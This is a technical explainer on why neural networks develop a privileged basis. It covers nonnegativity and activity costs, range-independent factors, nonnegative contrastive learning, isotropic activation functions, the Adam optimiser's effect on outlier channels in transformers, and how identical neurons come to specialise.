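Suppose two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, each range from −1 to 1. A neuron that codes e₁ alone needs a bias of 1 to keep its activity from going negative. Because the factors are independent, e₁ will sometimes be −1 when e₂ is 1. A neuron that codes 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ would then fall to −1.4 without a bias, so it needs a bias of 1.4.

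Both neurons have the same variance, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, but the mixed one has a higher average activity. A neuron's mean squared activity is its variance plus the square of its mean, which here equals the bias. If the factors are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, their variance is ⅓, so the mean squared activity is 1.33 for the neuron that codes e₁ and 2.29 for the mixed neuron. A later layer can recover both factors only if there is a second mixed neuron, such as 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂. The mixed pair has a total mean squared activity of 4.59, compared with 2.67 for a pair with one neuron per factor. If activity could be negative, neither pair would need biases and both totals would be 0.67.

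In general, if the factors range from −a to a with variance σ², a neuron that combines them with weights M₁, M₂, … has a mean squared activity of

σ²(M₁² + M₂² + …) + a²(|M₁| + |M₂| + …)²

The second term is the squared bias, which contains the sum of the absolute weights. Nonnegativity therefore turns a squared penalty on activity into something like an ℓ1 penalty on the mixing of factors within a neuron.

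Unlike the ℓ1 penalty in the toy autoencoder, the cost of a large bias discourages factors from sharing a neuron, which makes neurons monosemantic, but a factor can still occupy several neurons. Whittington and colleagues note that four copies of a neuron, each with half the activity and half the outgoing weights, cost exactly as much as the original.

### The two theorems and a correction

The first theorem assumes that the factors are independent, with the same variance and symmetric range, and that each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of factors plus a bias. It also holds the total variance of the neurons fixed, since otherwise the lowest-energy code would have no activity. Among the nonnegative codes that satisfy these conditions, those with the lowest energy have at most one factor per neuron. However, a code can meet the variance requirement by representing one factor strongly and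 leaving out the rest.

The second theorem removes this loophole. The network now observes only mixtures of the factors, and a linear readout must reconstruct these mixtures without error. The lowest-energy codes then represent every factor and still have at most one per neuron, provided that:

- the patterns by which different factors affect the observations are at right angles and equally strong, which is approximately true of random mixtures with many more observations than factors;
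- the sum of the squared readout weights is fixed;
- the neurons' activity is nonnegative and depends linearly on the factors.

There must also be at least as many neurons as factors, so the theorem doesn't apply to superposition.

The published version left out the assumption of linearity and required only that the readout weights be finite. Whittington and colleagues later corrected both points, crediting Jacob Zavatone-Veth with spotting the error in the proof. If readout weights can grow freely, the network can lower the cost of firing by shrinking its activity and enlarging the weights to compensate, as in sparse coding without normalisation.

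The missing linearity assumption matters more for ReLU networks. The correction gives a counterexample with two uniform factors and four neurons. Let u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2. One neuron carries u when u is positive, another carries −u when u is negative, and the other two do the same for v. No neuron needs a bias. Every neuron responds to both factors, yet the total cost is 0.67, half that of the best linear code with equally large readout weights.

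The same construction applied directly to e₁ and e₂ also has an energy of 0.67. Splitting positive and negative values between neurons therefore restores the rotational symmetry, and the two codes no longer differ in energy. The theorems don't cover nonlinear codes like this one, so the evidence for nonlinear networks comes from experiments.

### What the networks learned

In the simplest experiment, a network with one linear hidden layer received a rotated mixture of six independent factors and had to output a different mixture of them. The loss penalised negative activity, squared activity and squared weights. The neurons specialised in single factors when all three penalties were present, but remained mixed when any one was removed.

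Whittington and colleagues then trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers. Every layer separated the factors when the inputs were linear mixtures. When they cubed each input, only the later layers separated the factors. This fits the theory, because the output is a linear function of the last hidden layer, while earlier layers have to undo the cubing.

The constraints also worked in autoencoders, including variational autoencoders trained on images of simple 3D scenes with six known factors. Adding a ReLU to the latent units of a standard variational autoencoder improved its disentanglement scores. Also penalizing the decoder's weights made the scores competitive with those of methods designed to separate factors. These results suggest that networks often find a separated code even where no theorem guarantees one.

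### Extremes matter more than independence

Features of real data are rarely independent. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) derived the exact condition under which each neuron in the best code depends on at most one feature. The condition holds for any finite dataset, given a linear autoencoder that receives the features directly, reconstructs them perfectly with nonnegative neurons, and minimises squared activity and squared weights.

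If the strength of each factor's encoding is held fixed, separating the factors always minimises the penalty on the weights, so whether the network separates or mixes them depends on the penalty on activity. Suppose two uncorrelated factors, s₁ and s₂, both range from −1 to 1. Two neurons that code them separately each need a bias of 1, and the squared biases add up to 2. If both factors reach −1 on the same input, a single neuron that codes s₁ + s₂ needs a bias of 2, which squares to 4, so separating gives the smaller penalty. But if low values never coincide and the sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron needs a bias of only 1.2, which squares to 1.44, so mixing gives the smaller penalty.

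To state the condition for two factors, subtract each factor's mean and, if necessary, flip its sign so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. Call the lowest values m₁ and m₂. The best code separates the factors if, for every pair of nonzero weights w₁ and w₂,

(lowest value of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)² + 2w₁w₂c > w₁²m₁² + w₂²m₂²

where c is the average of s₁s₂, which measures how the factors vary together. If any pair of weights breaks the inequality, at least some neurons in the best code are mixed. The relative importance of the activity and weight penalties doesn't affect the result.

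### The ellipse test

Dorrell and colleagues also give a geometric version of the condition. Each input is a point with coordinates s₁ and s₂, and the convex hull of the data is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. The condition compares this hull with the curve yᵀF⁻¹y = 1, where y is a point in the plane and F is a two-by-two matrix with m₁² and m₂² on the diagonal and −c in the other two places. When the curve is an ellipse, as it often is, the best code separates the factors if the ellipse lies inside the hull and mixes them if part of it sticks out.

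For uncorrelated factors that range from −1 to 1, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. If the data reach all four corners of the square, the hull is the whole square and contains the circle. Trimming all four corners equally doesn't change the best code until the square becomes a regular octagon, with 17% less area. Any deeper cut enters the circle, and the best code becomes mixed.

Correlation stretches the circle towards two opposite corners but never pushes it outside the square. Two strongly correlated factors therefore still separate if every combination of their extremes occurs in the data. Dorrell and colleagues call such factors range independent, a property shared by all statistically independent factors and many dependent ones.

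One test of the condition's exactness compared two datasets that differed by a single point. With the point included, the hull enclosed the ellipse and every neuron in the optimal code carried one factor. Without it, part of the ellipse lay outside the hull and some neurons carried a mix of factors. In a further test on many generated datasets, the condition correctly predicted which optimal codes would be separated, while a standard measure of statistical dependence between the factors did not.

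A single point can matter this much only because the theory requires perfect reconstruction. Another test used the four corners of a square as data, with one corner making up 1% of the samples. The optimal code separated the factors when reconstruction errors were penalized heavily. With a lighter penalty, the network reconstructed the rare corner poorly and mixed the factors, which used less energy. In practice, the factors probably separate only if their extreme combinations are common enough to be worth representing.

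### Cutting corners in nonlinear networks

Dorrell and colleagues tested the same idea in nonlinear networks, where the exact condition no longer applies. In one task, a network with 25 hidden ReLU neurons received a 9 by 9 image with one bright pixel. It had to output two numbers from one to nine, one for the region containing the pixel and one for the pixel's position within that region. When all combinations were equally common and the loss penalised squared activity and squared weights, separate groups of neurons coded the two numbers, but the neurons mixed them when the penalties and the ReLU were removed.

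The experimenters then made the two numbers dependent in different ways. Removing combinations from one corner of the nine-by-nine grid produced mixed neurons, though removing a single combination wasn't enough. Removing combinations along the diagonals, or repeating some combinations to correlate the numbers, had much less effect, even when it made the numbers just as dependent. The same pattern appeared in an autoencoder trained on three factors and in another trained on realistic images. The second autoencoder limited its latent units to a few discrete levels instead of using the nonnegativity and activity constraints.

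The idea also explains some results in recurrent networks, which update their hidden activity step by step. Suppose such a network must produce the waves cos(t) and cos(2t). Whenever cos(2t) is −1, cos(t) is 0, so the two waves never reach their minimum together. Dorrell and colleagues proved that the best linear code mixes two waves if one frequency is a whole-number multiple of the other, and separates them if the ratio of the frequencies is irrational. For other ratios, such as 3 to 2, they have a partial proof, but their trained networks separated the waves.

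Dorrell and colleagues ran a similar test to address a puzzle from neuroscience. Grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves, shifted their firing towards rewards in one experiment but continued to code only position in another. In the first, the rewards stayed in fixed places, so some combinations of position and reward never occurred. The researchers trained linear recurrent networks to track both position and displacement from a reward, in a mix of rooms with fixed and randomly placed rewards. As they increased the share of rooms with fixed rewards, separate neurons continued to code position and displacement until all the rooms had them.

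### Why a sparsity penalty did not separate the factors

Whittington and colleagues also tried sparsity penalties of various strengths in the six-factor task, and none separated the factors. Penalising the weights for sparsity didn't help either. They conclude that a ReLU separates factors by preventing negative activity, not by making activity sparse. This seems to conflict with the toy autoencoder, where an ℓ1 penalty reliably moves each feature onto one neuron.

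A calculation that appears in neither paper reconciles the results. Suppose two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, are each uniform between −1 and 1, and two neurons encode them with activity that can be negative. If each neuron encodes one factor, its mean absolute activity is 0.5, for a total of 1.0. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives the neurons activities of (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2 and lowers the total to about 0.94, so an ℓ1 penalty favours mixing.

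Now suppose that each factor is zero except on a fraction p of inputs, chosen independently. The totals become p for the aligned code and √2 p(1 − p/3) for the rotated one:

| Share of inputs on which each factor is active | Aligned code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 5% | 0.050 | 0.070 |

When only one factor is active, the rotated code spreads it over two neurons, which makes the ℓ1 penalty 41% larger than in the aligned code. When both are active, they partly cancel on one of the neurons, which lowers the rotated code's penalty. The two codes have the same average penalty when each factor is active on about 88% of inputs. Below that, the aligned code has the lower penalty, so features don't have to be very rare for an ℓ1 penalty to favour single neurons.

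Whittington and colleagues' own results support this explanation. They separately trained an autoencoder on six categories, only one of which was present at a time, as in the toy autoencoder. In this case an ℓ1 penalty did separate the categories, as did their constraints. They also proved that, with a linear readout of fixed size, each neuron represents at most one category in the lowest-energy nonnegative code. The readout is easiest when the activity patterns for different categories are at right angles, and two nonnegative patterns can be at right angles only if no neuron is active in both.

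The calculation would come out differently for dense factors if the neurons had to be nonnegative. Each neuron's mean absolute activity would then equal its bias, so the total would be 2.8 for the mixed pair 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ and 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂, compared with 2 for the aligned pair. But the preference for aligned neurons is weaker than with squared activity. Splitting 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ into separate neurons for 0.8e₁ and −0.6e₂ leaves the total unchanged, because the biases still add up to 1.4. Dorrell and colleagues therefore guarantee only that a separated code is no worse under an ℓ1 penalty, whereas range-independent factors always separate if the penalty is a higher power of activity.

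### Nonnegative contrastive learning

Nonnegativity has also produced more selective neurons in image networks of practical size. Contrastive learning trains a network without labels on altered copies of photographs, such as copies with different crops or colours. The loss is lower when copies of the same photograph produce similar outputs and copies of different photographs produce dissimilar ones. Similarity is usually measured by the inner product of the output vectors, so the loss has rotational symmetry.

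*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a ReLU to the outputs of standard contrastive learning and changes nothing else. The loss has no explicit cost of firing, but it pushes the inner products between the outputs for unrelated images towards zero, and the inner product of two nonnegative vectors is zero only if they share no active neuron. If two kinds of image have the outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), rotating them by 45 degrees would make one entry negative, which the ReLU prevents.

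Wang and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, the best solution is unique apart from the order and scale of the neurons. In that solution, each neuron indicates how likely an image is to belong to one hidden category, such as a breed of dog. The proof requires that there are as many neurons as categories, that the two images in every matching pair are drawn independently from the same category, and that each category has at least one image that belongs to no other.

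About 90% of the outputs were zero for any given image, while ordinary contrastive learning produced almost no zeros. Some neurons died (86 of 512 in one example). Letting a small gradient through for negative inputs improved the variety of features on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but worked less well than a plain ReLU on ImageNet-100, which contains larger photographs. On ImageNet-100, the 100 best-separated output neurons had a disentanglement score more than five times as high as with ordinary training, but the average scores over all output neurons were nearly equal, so only some of the neurons benefited.

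*Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how selective neurons were for image classes by calculating the share of each neuron's activating images that came from its most common class. On ImageNet-100, this share averaged 12.3% with nonnegative outputs and 1.0% without them. A neuron with no preference among the 100 classes would have a share of 1%. The improvement is large, but most neurons still responded to many classes.

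*Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (Cui, Zhang and Hu, 2026) attributes part of the remaining mixing to features that different kinds of image share. The loss strengthens a "blue sky" feature when it pulls together two copies of a photograph of a bird. But it weakens the same feature when it pushes the bird away from a plane against the same sky. During training on CIFAR-100, neurons that were active more often had more variable gradients and were less selective for one class.

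Adding a gate that can switch off individual output neurons for each image, with a penalty that encourages it to do so, raised class selectivity on ImageNet-100 from 14.9% to 36.1% and slightly improved classification accuracy. However, class selectivity is biased against features that many classes share. A neuron that responded only to blue sky would be monosemantic but would score poorly, because many classes contain sky. Some of the gain may come from removing such features rather than separating them.

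The ReLU had little effect on accuracy when labels were correct. Zhang and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted a linear classifier to their outputs, replacing a fraction of the training labels with random wrong ones. The table gives the accuracy on correctly labelled test images, in percent:

| Wrong training labels | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, nonnegative | ImageNet-100, ordinary | ImageNet-100, nonnegative |
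|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54.6 | 52.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 53.2 | 54.2 | 63.3 | 65.5 |
| 30% | 52.1 | 52.7 | 60.1 | 63.8 |
| 60% | 49.5 | 51.5 | 54.9 | 60.8 |
| 90% | 35.4 | 45.0 | 34.5 | 48.1 |

Classifiers can still learn when 90% of the labels are wrong because the errors are spread over 99 other classes, so the correct label is still the most common. The 1.8-point loss on CIFAR-100 with clean labels may not be typical, since Wang and colleagues found a gain of 1.1 points on the same dataset and Cui and colleagues a gain of about 1 point.

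Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage under noise to monosemantic neurons, which they argue are less prone to fitting wrong labels. They reproduced the effect in a toy model with 40 features and 20 neurons. With correct labels, a network in superposition reached 58% accuracy, compared with 50% for a network that gave 20 features one neuron each and dropped the rest. With 90% of the labels wrong, the network in superposition reached 26% and the other reached 31%. But the two networks also differed in how many features they stored, and in the image experiments a linear classifier could undo any rotation of the outputs. Alignment with single neurons is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, and the sparser outputs that the ReLU produces may account for much of it.

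## Activation functions and optimisers that single out neurons

A network can develop a privileged basis without added noise or any penalty, including one for firing, because two standard parts of training already treat neurons or weights one at a time: the activation function and the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

### Rotation before and after the activation function

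Suppose two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1). ReLU turns these into (1, 0), and rotating the result by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). If the rotation comes first, the inputs become (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The results differ in direction and length, so undoing the rotation in the next layer does not restore the original function. The same problem arises with any nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately.

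An isotropic activation function changes only the length of the activation vector, by an amount that depends only on that length:

f(x) = σ(|x|) · x/|x|

Rotation preserves |x|, so rotating before or after an isotropic function gives the same result. Isotropic functions are therefore a useful control, because a network that uses one is still nonlinear but its activation function has no preferred axes.

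Tanh, an older activation function that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, has a close isotropic counterpart. The two agree on a neuron axis, where both turn (1.41, 0) into (0.89, 0). They differ on the diagonal, where ordinary tanh turns (1, 1), an input of the same length, into (0.76, 0.76) and isotropic tanh turns it into (0.63, 0.63). The isotropic output has length 0.89 in both cases, while the ordinary output has length 1.08 on the diagonal.

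### Moving the special directions

If the activation function makes neuron axes special, then applying it along other directions should make those directions special instead. Bird tested this in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) with small autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits and on CIFAR photographs. The networks applied tanh along directions Bird chose, which seldom coincided with the neuron axes. One network had 24 neurons and 48 chosen directions.

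Bird used a cone extending about 26 degrees on each side of its centre to measure how activations aligned with the special directions. For every pair of these directions, Bird rotated the cone through a full circle in the plane containing both and recorded the share of activations inside it at each angle. In the untrained network, the share was low at every angle. After training, it rose near special directions and fell between them. It peaked at around 90% in some planes but stayed near zero in many others, so the activations had gathered around only some of the special directions. The activations did not align with the neuron axes.

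The networks had an activation function only after the layer Bird measured. The limits of tanh at −1 and 1 therefore couldn't have shaped these activations directly and must have done so through the gradients during training. Bird also trained with momentum gradient descent, which adds a running average of past gradients to the current one, and left out normalisation and weight penalties, so that little besides the activation function could favour particular directions.

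Bird's next paper, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), includes a calculation of how this could work. During backpropagation, an ordinary activation function multiplies each component of the gradient by the function's slope at that neuron. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero but only 0.07 at 2. If two neurons hold (2, 0), a gradient of (1, 1) becomes (0.07, 1), which points almost entirely along the second axis. If the activations and gradient are both rotated by 45 degrees, the neurons hold (1.41, 1.41), the gradient is (0, 1.41), and both slopes are 0.21. The gradient then becomes (0, 0.30), which is much shorter but points the same way. How training moves the activations therefore depends on how they lie relative to the axes. With an isotropic function, rotating the activations and the incoming gradient would only rotate the resulting gradient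 by the same angle.

The calculation covers one training step in one layer. It shows that the axes affect learning, but not that activations must end up aligned with them.

### Ordinary and isotropic functions compared

The same paper compares the two kinds of function directly in autoencoders. Each autoencoder compressed the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR image into a narrow layer, for example of 18, 24 or 32 neurons, then passed the signal through up to three more layers of the same width before expanding it to full size. Bird trained five networks with each kind of function for 125 passes through the data, changing only the activation function.

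For every pair of neuron axes, Bird projected the activations near the plane containing both axes onto that plane, then overlaid all the planes in one picture. With ordinary tanh, the activations gathered during training into narrow beams, often along the neuron axes and sometimes along the diagonals between them. With isotropic tanh, they stayed more evenly spread. Some of the deeper isotropic networks also formed clusters, but generally away from the axes, which suggests these clusters came from the data or the task.

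In one set of 18-neuron networks, the number of projected points rose from about 2,000 early in training to about 200,000 with ordinary tanh, but stayed near 2,000 with isotropic tanh. Bird concludes that the great majority of activations had aligned. The count exaggerates the alignment, because an activation on one axis lies in all 17 planes that contain the axis and so can appear 17 times. About 12,000 images, less than a quarter of the training set, could produce 200,000 points.

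Overlaying planes can also make unaligned data look faintly aligned. Bird showed this with random Gaussian data, in which weak clusters sometimes appeared on the axes. The beams in the trained networks were much stronger, but Bird compared the pictures by eye, without a statistical test of alignment.

The alignment didn't seem to improve the networks' reconstructions. On CIFAR images standardised to have similar pixel statistics, isotropic tanh gave a lower reconstruction error than ordinary tanh at every width and depth tested. Without standardisation the results were mixed, and in one wider network ordinary tanh did best. Bird treats these results as preliminary, but they count against the idea that networks align features with neurons because the task requires it.

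### Alignment with the diagonals

Bird repeated the comparison with leaky ReLU, which keeps positive inputs and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. Unlike tanh, it doesn't flatten out for large inputs, so vanishing gradients at those inputs can't explain any alignment. The isotropic version again produced smoother distributions. The ordinary version produced narrow beams, but in the first compressed layer these usually lay along a single diagonal and rarely along a neuron axis.

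An activation on a diagonal uses several neurons equally, so these networks had a privileged basis without giving each direction its own neuron. Bird suggests that the diagonal is special because leaky ReLU leaves a vector unchanged only when all its components are positive. In a layer of 18 neurons, only one of the 262,144 possible combinations of signs is all positive. Activations that move along this diagonal cross between the region where leaky ReLU leaves them unchanged and the region where it shrinks every component.

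The symmetry of the activation function seems to matter. Negating the input to tanh only flips the sign of its output, which isn't true of leaky ReLU. When Bird built versions of leaky ReLU with this symmetry, the beams lay along the neuron axes more often, as they had with tanh. Beams along the axes were also denser in wider tanh networks, but in some networks with only 12 neurons the activations seemed to avoid the axes.

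Beams on the axes would not prove that neurons carry recognisable features. Bird acknowledges that proving this requires dividing the images into meaningful categories and checking whether each category has its own neuron. The earlier study reports some such neurons but notes that the choice of categories is subjective.

### What a network without special neurons allows

*Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (Bird, 2026) uses the restored symmetry to make weight matrices diagonal, so that each neuron connects to only one neuron in the next layer. In an isotropic network, rotating the layers on either side of a weight matrix can do this without changing what the network computes. With ordinary tanh, the only such transformations that preserve what the network computes are swapping neurons and flipping their signs.

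Bird tried this on image classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Diagonalising the connections between these layers changed the outputs by less than 0.001%, which is probably rounding error. Removing the 50 neurons with the weakest connections, without retraining, changed the outputs by about 4%. The one-to-one wiring comes from a choice of coordinates after training. Although it looks like what interpretability researchers hope to find, it doesn't show that any of the resulting neurons corresponds to a feature.

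All these networks are small, and the alignment experiments used layers of at most 32 neurons. Bird leaves transformers as a longer-term goal because they combine many operations that could each favour different directions. This work does not test whether a large language model with isotropic activation functions would have fewer single-neuron features, or whether it would perform as well.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

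Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction of steepest descent. Rotating the coordinates changes the numbers that describe this direction but not the direction itself. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, instead changes each weight i by

−η · mᵢ / √vᵢ

where η is the learning rate, mᵢ is a running average of the gradient for that weight, and vᵢ is a running average of its square. (The full rule includes a small constant that prevents division by zero.) Weights with consistently small gradients therefore take larger steps than they would under gradient descent.

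On the first step, each ratio is 1 or −1. A gradient of (3, 1) therefore produces a step in the direction (1, 1), ignoring the overall minus sign. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns the gradient into (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again steps along (1, 1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. The loss surface is the same in both cases, but Adam moves in a different direction in each. Gradient descent would follow (3, 1) both times.

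Rotating Adam's running averages along with the weights doesn't solve this. Along a diagonal between two axes, the average squared gradient is (v₁ + v₂)/2 plus the average of g₁g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients along the two axes. Adam doesn't store that last average, and Bird points out that it can't be recovered once Adam has squared each component separately.

The effect can be large even in simple problems. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* compared nine optimisers on a matrix-fitting task. Four are unaffected by rotating the coordinates, and five rescale each coordinate separately. All four rotation-independent optimisers recovered the underlying matrix with an error below 0.3 at some learning rate, but none of the other five did at any rate tested. The separate rescaling also makes Adam fast. A version with a single shared scale needed about eight times as many steps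 to fit the data.

### Outlier channels in transformers

The clearest sign of Adam's bias toward individual coordinates in language models is in the residual stream. Tim Dettmers had reported that a few of its coordinates, or channels, reach values up to 20 times as large as any other. Elhage and colleagues also found such outliers in their 200-million-parameter model, where 20 to 60 of the 1,280 channels in a typical layer exceeded an absolute value of 6 at least once in a test batch.

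This was unexpected because no activation function acts directly on the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and writes to it through weight matrices, which can absorb a rotation. The excess kurtosis across channels should therefore be close to zero, as it is for features in random directions. A clearly positive value indicates a privileged basis, but a value of zero doesn't rule one out, because the strengths of the features could be Gaussian.

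Elhage and colleagues considered two explanations besides Adam. The first was layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before it enters each layer and usually learns a separate scale for each channel. When they used a version that treats all directions alike, with a single learned scale and no mean subtraction, the tails were, if anything, heavier.

The second was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding a small number to a much larger one loses digits, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate channels. Rotating the finished model barely changed its loss, which counts against this for ordinary use of the model but not for training. They therefore trained two new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers:

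- In one, all layers used the same rotation. The residual stream had an excess kurtosis of almost exactly zero, but the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers did their calculations.
- In the other, every read and write used a different rotation. The residual stream again looked Gaussian, and only small tails appeared inside the layers, mainly the early ones.

Both models learned as well as the original, so the transformer didn't need aligned channels to perform well. The second model's results also suggest that a single layer has only a weak effect, and that large outliers develop when many layers share the same axes. Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam because it was the strongest remaining influence that depends on the axes, but they hadn't trained a model without it.

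In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter language model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with momentum gradient descent. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed around zero with gradient descent. Both runs reached the same loss, so the difference didn't come from one model being worse. Adam needed only about a sixteenth as many steps, which explains why few people would train a large language model with momentum gradient descent.

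### More than one cause

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, repeated the comparison with a 130-million-parameter model and more optimisers. They also built OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rule in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. OrthoAdam still rescales each coordinate separately, but those coordinates are no longer the model's own axes. The table converts their figures to excess kurtosis. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

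| Optimiser | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 137 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (Adam without the averaged gradient) | 67.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum, 8 times longer | 2.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum, 8 times longer | 0.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 0.0 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam is the most informative case because it removes the outliers, even though it trains for as long as Adam and reaches nearly the same perplexity. The outliers therefore depend on the choice of axes, not just the speed of training.

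However, all five models modified the standard transformer by using a single normalisation scale and a modified softmax. Softmax divides each attention head's attention among the tokens available to it. The shares normally add up to 1, so even when no token is useful, the head must still attend to something, often the first token. The modified softmax allows the shares to add up to less than 1.

When Kaul and colleagues restored either ordinary softmax or a normalisation that learns a scale for each channel, the outliers returned even with OrthoAdam. Excess kurtosis was 320 with ordinary softmax, 185 with standard layer normalisation, and 378 with another normalisation that learns per-channel scales. Adam is therefore not the only possible cause. Elhage and colleagues removed the scales and kept Adam, while Kaul and colleagues replaced Adam and kept the scales, and both still found heavy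 tails. Adam or the scales alone may be enough to produce heavy tails, in which case removing only one would reveal little about how much it contributes.

The outliers with ordinary softmax were mostly on the first token, which was a separate problem. In a longer run with OrthoAdam, excess kurtosis was 443 on the first token but only 17 on the others. With Adam, it was 512 on the first token and 139 on the others. So changing the optimiser removed most of the effect on ordinary tokens, and changing softmax dealt with the rest of the effect on the first token.

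Some newer optimisers at least partly avoid Adam's dependence on the axes. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) proves that if the data is rotated, suitable versions of Shampoo and SOAP learn the same solution, rotated in the same way. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) compares Adam with another newer optimiser, Muon, which adjusts step sizes along directions of the whole gradient matrix instead of for each weight. Kimi K2, a language model with a trillion parameters, was trained with a variant of Muon. But developers usually still use Adam for the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the residual stream, so Adam could continue to favour individual channels there.

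The available measurements for Muon are weak evidence either way. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models fine-tuned with Muon had lower activation kurtosis than those fine-tuned with Adam on four of eight tasks, slightly higher on two, and about the same on two. Fine-tuning makes limited changes to an existing model, so it may preserve whatever axes the original training favoured. A reader of Caples and Neuhaus's post similarly guessed that the privileged basis would persist after a switch from Adam to gradient descent partway through training, because nothing in gradient descent counteracts it.

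### From special axes to readable neurons

Heavy tails are weak evidence of how many channels carry features. If one of a residual stream's 768 channels is 20 times as large as the typical size of the others, the excess kurtosis is about 88 even when the other 767 are Gaussian. Outlier channels might not carry features either. Kaul and colleagues suspect that they are a by-product of the optimiser, because the same channels are large whatever the input. Caples and Neuhaus, however, mention early evidence, without giving details, that features found by sparse autoencoders line up with the outlier channels.

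*Network Dissection* (Bau et al., 2017), an older study, looked directly for readable features in image classifiers. It compared the image regions that strongly activated each unit with regions that people had labelled as objects, parts, textures or colours. Bau and colleagues counted how many different concepts had a matching unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, then gradually rotated the layer's activations and counted again. The number of matched concepts fell as the rotation increased, although the rotation lost no information and a later layer could have undone it.

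If concepts lay in random directions, the rotated units should have matched about as many concepts as the original units. They matched fewer, which is good evidence that AlexNet's features tend to align with its neurons, although not every unit matched a concept even before rotation. The result doesn't identify the cause, but AlexNet is usually trained with momentum gradient descent, so its ReLUs are a likelier explanation than Adam.

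A ReLU leaves room for polysemantic neurons because it breaks rotational symmetry only when some inputs fall below zero. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, range from 0 to 1, and two ReLU neurons hold

h₁ = x₁ + x₂  and  h₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 1

Neither h₁ nor h₂ can be negative, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The next layer can recover the two features exactly, as (h₁ + h₂ − 1)/2 and (h₁ − h₂ + 1)/2, even though both neurons respond to both features. An ordinary ReLU therefore makes single-neuron features possible but doesn't by itself rule out the alternatives. A penalty on activity could make this code worse than one with a neuron for each feature, and some activation functions, such as SoLU, favour single neurons more strongly by making neurons suppress one another.

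## How identical neurons come to specialise

Activation functions and optimisers can make the neuron axes special, but they treat all the neurons in a layer alike, so permutation symmetry remains. At the start of training, the neurons differ only in their random weights. According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026), separate training runs often learn much the same features in a layer, and the starting weights determine which neuron learns which feature.

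The neurons can remain interchangeable even when an engineer tries to make them different, for example by removing different inputs from each one. If a neuron has no connection to one pixel of an image, the surrounding pixels often provide enough information to estimate that pixel's brightness, so the neuron can still take on any role in the layer.

Random differences explain why neurons don't stay identical, but not why a small difference should grow until each neuron carries one feature. The neurons could just as well become slightly different mixtures of features.

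### The plateau

*Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (Saad and Solla, 1995) works out a simple case of this specialisation. A fixed network, the teacher, labels random inputs, and a second network, the student, learns to reproduce the labels. Each teacher neuron plays the role of a feature, so specialisation is easy to measure by checking whether a student neuron's incoming weights match those of one teacher neuron.

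In the main case, the teacher and student networks each have m hidden neurons with an S-shaped activation function, and each network's output is the sum of those neurons' activations. The teacher's weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Training changes only the weights into the student's hidden neurons and uses each example once. The overlap between a student neuron and a teacher neuron is the inner product of their weight vectors. After successful training, each student neuron has an overlap of 1 with one teacher neuron and 0 with the rest.

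But the student first reaches a state in which all its neurons are alike. With a small learning rate, each one has the same overlap with every teacher neuron:

R = 1/√(m(2m − 1))

For m = 3 this is 0.26, so every student neuron is an equal mixture of the three features. The error then stays at about 0.02 for a long time, so Saad and Solla call this stage a plateau.

The plateau is a saddle point. If a student neuron's overlap with one teacher neuron rises by a small amount r and its overlap with each of the others falls by r/(m − 1), the error doesn't change to first order. Training therefore appears to have stalled while r grows exponentially. With three neurons and a learning rate of 0.1, r grows by a factor of 2.7 for every 217 examples per input dimension. Saad and Solla started with overlaps of at most 10⁻¹². Starting from that size, r takes roughly 5,500 examples per input dimension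 to reach 0.1, but starting from 0.01 it would take only about 500. Once r is large, each student neuron aligns with a different teacher neuron and the error falls towards zero.

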